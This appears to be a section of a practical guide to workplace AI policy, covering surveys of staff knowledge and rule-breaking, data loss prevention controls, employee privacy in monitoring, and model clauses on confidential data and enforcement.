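> Staff may enter another organisation's confidential information into an AI tool only if the approved list marks the tool for that use and the contract with that organisation allows it. If the contract does not clearly allow it, staff must ask the legal team first. The AI lead may mark a tool for this use only if the provider's contract forbids training on the information, allows disclosure only where the service needs it and on equally strict terms, and lets the company have the information deleted. The AI lead must keep a dated copy of those terms. Staff must not enter the company's most valuable trade secrets, as listed by each department head, into any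 AI tool without the legal team's written approval. They must not enter legal advice, or ask an AI tool about a dispute, claim or investigation, unless a company lawyer has told them to and named the tool. They must not enter documents received in a lawsuit without the legal team's approval. Only people on the insider list may enter unpublished information that could affect a listed company's share price, and only into a tool approved for it. Staff must treat any output based on another organisation's information as that organisation's confidential information, and must delete the chat and uploaded files when the legal team asks. These rules do not stop staff from discussing their own pay or working conditions.

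## Whether staff follow the rules, and how they are enforced

Under the model clauses so far, staff are supposed to check their login, classify text, save outputs and report mistakes, usually while trying to finish something else. Surveys suggest that many people know little about what happens to their data and that breaking AI rules is common. Software can catch some mistakes.

### What staff know about their data

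Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 people in Europe who use ChatGPT at work. Of these, 103 reported that their employer had some policy on it. The other 121 reported none, though some may have had one without knowing. All of them marked eleven statements as true, false or unsure. In shortened form, the statements were:

1. OpenAI automatically records your IP address, device, country and time of use.
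2. ChatGPT constantly tracks which kinds of content you like.
3. OpenAI is responsible for privacy violations concerning third parties.
4. OpenAI claims to keep online communication channels secure.
5. OpenAI collects the personal information in documents you upload.
6. ChatGPT stores the information from any identity check.
7. ChatGPT trains on what you enter, which indirectly opens it to other users.
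8. Training is on by default, but you can opt out.
9. The privacy policy guarantees that OpenAI removes identifying details from personal information.
10. ChatGPT can give your personal information to third parties without further notice.
11. OpenAI shares personal information with hosting and cloud companies.

The average score was 36%. People with a policy scored 39% on average and people without one 34%, a gap of about half a question. The difference is statistically significant, but having a policy explains only about 2% of the variation in scores. Guessing true or false on every question would score about 50%, but "unsure" counted as wrong, so people who often chose it scored badly.

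According to the study, 90% wrongly believed the ninth statement, about identifying details, and 84% the fourth, about encryption. The fourth is a poor test because OpenAI does encrypt data in transit, so a well-informed person might reasonably mark it true. The mistake about identifying details is more worrying, because an employee who thinks OpenAI strips out customers' names has little reason to remove them herself.

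The researchers also compared rules about who may use ChatGPT with rules about how staff may use it, and found hardly any difference in how often people used it or for how many tasks. This doesn't mean the content of a policy is unimportant, because many people had both kinds of rule and the study measured how much they used ChatGPT, not whether they followed the rules. Only 12 people worked somewhere that required training first, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of training.

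The answers date from about early 2024, when few companies had business accounts, and the researchers didn't record which kind of account people used. A single survey also can't show that policies make staff better informed. As Nirschl and colleagues acknowledge, employers that already take privacy seriously may be more likely both to write a policy and to have well-informed staff.

### How software companies pass on their rules

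Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed managers at 11 organisations in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and India for *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations*. They found four settings, and some companies fell under more than one.

| Setting | Companies | What the rules concentrate on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots only for work other than software development | 3 | Permitted and forbidden tasks |
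| Commercial chatbot without a company licence | 4 | Data that staff must keep out |
| Commercial chatbot under a company licence | 7 | Which chatbot staff use, and its settings |
| Chatbot on the company's own servers | 3 | Checking the output |

A company without a licence depends most on staff remembering the rules, but a company with its own chatbot can build some of the rules into it. One aviation company's chatbot blocks developers from uploading documents but allows managers with a higher security clearance to do so.

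Only three of the companies had a formal policy document. Most passed the rules on by word of mouth, email or a company-wide announcement, often as a single sentence telling staff not to share confidential information. Managers at smaller companies said this worked well and had caused no misunderstandings. The researchers didn't interview staff at these companies, so they couldn't check this. An employer that relies on word of mouth would also struggle to satisfy a regulator like Victoria's, which found even written general policies inadequate.

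Two companies thought that developers would overlook a policy stored on the intranet, so they made staff read it in the chatbot before getting access. This is easy to do and gives the employer a record that each person saw the rules. But people are used to clicking through terms and conditions, and staff who open a different chatbot won't see the text.

Training was the most common way to get staff to comply, and managers generally thought it worked better than pointing people to a document. An Indian IT services company repeats its training every six months, with examples for each role, and blocks outside chatbots with firewalls. Some companies keep junior engineers off chatbots until they have shown they can use them responsibly.

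None of the 11 companies had a rule about what happens when someone breaks the policy. They said this was because no one had broken it yet, which is hard to believe given what staff admit in surveys.

### What staff admit

In the most detailed survey, 66% of office workers who had used AI for work had used a tool they believed their employer's rules forbade (PagerDuty, *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work*, 2026). PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents, paid Wakefield Research to question 1,250 office workers in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US in April 2026. All worked outside IT at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The figure for Australia was 70% (Mitchell, *Australian office staff flout AI rules, study finds*, 2026).

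Other surveys point the same way:

- In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.
- IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*, on a survey that IBM sponsored, found that 80% of American office workers use AI in their jobs but only 22% rely solely on tools from their employer.
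- Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. The study appears to come from Ricoh, which sells office equipment and services.

These percentages aren't comparable, since PagerDuty asked whether people had ever done it and Hale's figure is monthly. Some unapproved tools aren't forbidden. PagerDuty, IBM and Ricoh all sell technology to employers and benefit from the impression that staff are out of control, but some people won't admit to breaking rules even in a survey.

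Among respondents to PagerDuty's survey who had broken the rules, 48% had faced formal consequences, such as a warning, and 53% had received informal feedback. If these figures are accurate, discipline is already common and hasn't stopped the practice, though the survey doesn't show whether people kept breaking the rules after being warned. Of all respondents, 81% thought their leaders had different rules or got different treatment, which suggests why staff may not take the rules seriously.

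There is little academic evidence on bans. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals. Some secretly used generative AI even though their companies banned it, three of them on their own laptops. One participant couldn't easily switch windows to read a chat message while colleagues waited in a meeting. A ban is harder on such an employee than on others, and the employer may have a legal duty to consider an exception.

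### What happens to one paste

Suppose a salesperson with a company laptop tries to paste a list of 400 customers into her personal ChatGPT account. A company that uses every common control would have five chances to notice:

1. A firewall or web filter compares the site's address with a list of blocked tools. If the company itself uses ChatGPT, it can't block the whole site, so this step doesn't stop her.
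2. A log-in control lets the site load but only for the company's workspace. With some providers, the company's network adds a label to each request naming the permitted workspace, and the provider refuses any other account.
3. If she gets past that, or opens a site without such a control, data loss prevention (DLP) software in the browser reads the text before it leaves the laptop. It looks for patterns, such as email addresses or valid card numbers, and may use a small model to judge the context.
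4. Depending on the settings, the software blocks the paste, removes the addresses, or warns her and suggests the approved tool.
5. The software logs the attempt, and the IT team reviews the log later.

An employee could still email a customer list home or photograph the screen. Half of PagerDuty's survey respondents had used AI for work on a personal device. Controls on the company laptop can't prevent that, but limits on exporting customer data in bulk would make it harder.

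Blocking is the most common control. In Netskope's data, nine in ten organisations block at least one AI tool, according to BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*. Only 23% of organisations say they have controls at the moment of use, according to Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026). Netskope sponsored that report, and the findings suit Netskope's products.

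The average organisation in Netskope's data sends about 18,000 prompts a month. If 2.6% of these are sensitive, as in Harmonic's annual count, that is 468 prompts. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 421 correct alerts and 175 false ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it would produce 877 false alerts. About two out of three warnings would then be wrong, and staff would soon learn to click past them.

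It therefore makes sense to block only what software recognises reliably and staff rarely need to send, such as card numbers and access keys, and to warn about everything else. PayPal adjusts its controls similarly. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that connects PayPal's developers and software to outside models. For uses that need it, the gateway checks each prompt and can block it, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the answer. The tolerance for false alarms varies by use, and the gateway doesn't send a prompt if it can't complete the check.

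Masking can prevent a model from doing its task correctly. For example, a model can't apply an age limit if the gateway has masked the date of birth, and a substitute date might give a wrong answer that looks right. The PayPal team accepts that detection is never certain and treats DLP as a way to reduce exposure. It also runs new controls in "shadow mode" before they block anything, to see how they would behave. A smaller company could test a new DLP rule this way for a few weeks.

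Warnings seem to change behaviour, though the evidence comes from an experiment with only ten computer science students. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave the students tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts, using text that contained names, addresses and social security numbers. The students didn't know the study was about privacy. Working in an imitation of ChatGPT, eight of the ten did nothing to protect the data.

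In a second session, a panel appeared when students tried to send sensitive details, with options to remove, replace or generalise them. Nine students tried to send a substantial amount of sensitive text. Three anonymised everything the panel had flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all. Only one student looked for sensitive data that the panel had missed. Four others noticed or suspected that there was more, such as a bank account number, and left it in.

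Every student saw the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. The researchers also built the panel to recognise certain details in prepared texts, and real software would make more mistakes. But the students relied on the panel, which is a good reason to tell staff that text may be unsafe to paste even when the software gives no warning.

**Log review** finds uploads that the other controls miss. The city of Eindhoven examined uploads from 23 September to 23 October 2025 and found that staff had put youth-care records, internal reports and CVs into public AI tools, according to a blog post by Lintermans. The city reported the breach on 23 October, blocked public AI sites, limited staff to Copilot in its own secured environment and asked OpenAI to delete the files. The review didn't cover uploads before 23 September.

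### A ban or an approved tool

A ban costs little and is easy to explain, and the employer doesn't have to read any contracts. A narrow ban can work well. Microsoft reportedly withheld one Claude model from its staff, for example, but they presumably had plenty of others. A complete ban leaves staff with no option except using AI tools on their own devices, where the employer can't see or protect what they enter. Nirschl and colleagues advise against blocking ChatGPT outright for much the same reason, although their survey did not test it.

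Supplying an approved tool doesn't stop staff from using others if it is poor or they don't know about it. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% had used AI to get around the limits of an approved tool. Two of the companies in Khojah's study, one in aviation and one in the car industry, offered staff a safer chatbot but hardly promoted it, largely because of the cost.

No published trial seems to compare a ban with an approved tool, so the choice rests on judgement. For most employers, the better option is to supply one good tool, block the others on company devices and answer requests for exceptions quickly. Speed matters because 39% of PagerDuty's respondents said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk a refusal. A ban is right for work in which one leak could endanger someone, such as child protection. An employer that can't afford a business account may also have to ban the use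 of AI with its confidential data.

### The privacy of staff

A log of prompts can reveal that an employee is ill, in debt, looking for another job or drafting a complaint about the manager who reads the log. Under the GDPR, the employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, must tell staff about it and should choose the least intrusive method that works. Blocking a website is much less intrusive than reading what people type into it.

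A Romanian company dismissed an engineer after reading his private messages on an account he had opened for work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights decided that the Romanian courts had not protected his privacy, partly because they hadn't checked whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring went. In Germany, the works council, which represents staff, has a say before an employer introduces software that can monitor them.

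Employers should also stop managers from using the data for other purposes. Microsoft says that, after discussions with works councils, it added a filter to Copilot that helps prevent the AI from judging employees based on workplace communications. Employers also need their own rule, because a manager who can read the logs can judge employees without Copilot.

A reasonable compromise is to collect statistics about all staff but read the text only after an alert or a reported incident. Two people, such as the AI lead and the data protection officer, should approve each reading. Monitoring software that can record an alert without keeping the full text is preferable, because a log of everything staff tried to leak would be a valuable target for attackers.

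### Reporting mistakes

When an employee pastes company data into a personal AI account, the employer usually finds out only if the employee says so, and the 72-hour deadline for telling a regulator leaves little time for delay. Employees who expect a formal warning have a strong reason to keep quiet. A third of the AI users in PagerDuty's survey would hide their use to avoid scrutiny from managers.

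The company should therefore promise in its policy not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report the same day. The chief executive of a small education company in Khojah's study sees mistakes as a sign that the training or the policy was also at fault. This applies to the clinic receptionist who pasted in a patient's letter. If she wanted a plain-language version, other receptionists probably do too, and the clinic could look for a safe way to produce one.

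The promise not to discipline staff who report mistakes shouldn't cover someone who takes a customer list to a new employer, hides a mistake or repeats one after training. In those cases, discipline has to apply to directors too, or staff will conclude that only they have to follow the rules. Discipline is also much easier to justify if the employer can show that the person had seen the rule. The policy should also make clear that the employer may still have to tell the customer about a reported mistake.

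The number of reports will probably rise at first, which may only mean that people trust the promise.

### Who updates the policy

The AI lead should look after both the policy and the list of approved tools. The lead should update the list whenever a provider's terms or models change. Staff can't absorb a new policy every month, so a yearly policy review is enough unless something goes wrong, the law changes or a new kind of tool arrives, as AI agents did. The review can also fill gaps. For example, none of the companies in Khojah's study had a rule on copyright in chatbot output, because the problem hadn't come up yet.

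The review should include people who use the tools every day. In PagerDuty's survey, 72% thought they understood AI for their own job better than the team managing AI. Some of them are surely wrong, but they know which rules get in the way of their work. Staff representatives should comment on any change to the monitoring.

Before each review, the employer could ask staff a few questions about its own rules, modelled on Nirschl's survey. These could include how long the provider keeps a chat, whether staff may paste in a client's contract, and whom to tell if they make a mistake. If most people get a question wrong, the wording or the training needs work. The employer could also check how many requests for new tools the AI lead refused and how long the answers took, because slow answers make people more likely to use personal accounts.

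### A model clause on enforcement

This clause is for a company with a business account and monitoring software. Its promise about honest mistakes goes further than the clause on tools and data, so a company that adopts both should delete the last sentence of the tools and data clause.

> The company blocks unapproved AI tools on its devices. Staff who need another tool may ask the AI lead, who must answer within five working days. Software on company devices checks what staff send to AI tools and may warn them, block the text or record the attempt. Staff must follow the data rules even if no warning appears. The company may read the content of a chat only to investigate a security alert, a reported mistake, a suspected serious breach or a legal claim, and only if the AI lead and the data protection officer both approve. Managers must not use AI logs to assess performance. The company deletes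 monitoring logs after 90 days unless an investigation or a legal duty requires them. The company will not discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report the same day, but this does not cover deliberate breaches, repeated breaches after training, or attempts to hide a mistake. These rules apply equally to directors, managers, employees and contractors. Everyone must repeat the training at least once a year. The AI lead must review this policy every year and after any serious incident or relevant change in the law. At each review, the AI lead must consult staff representatives and tell all staff what has changed.
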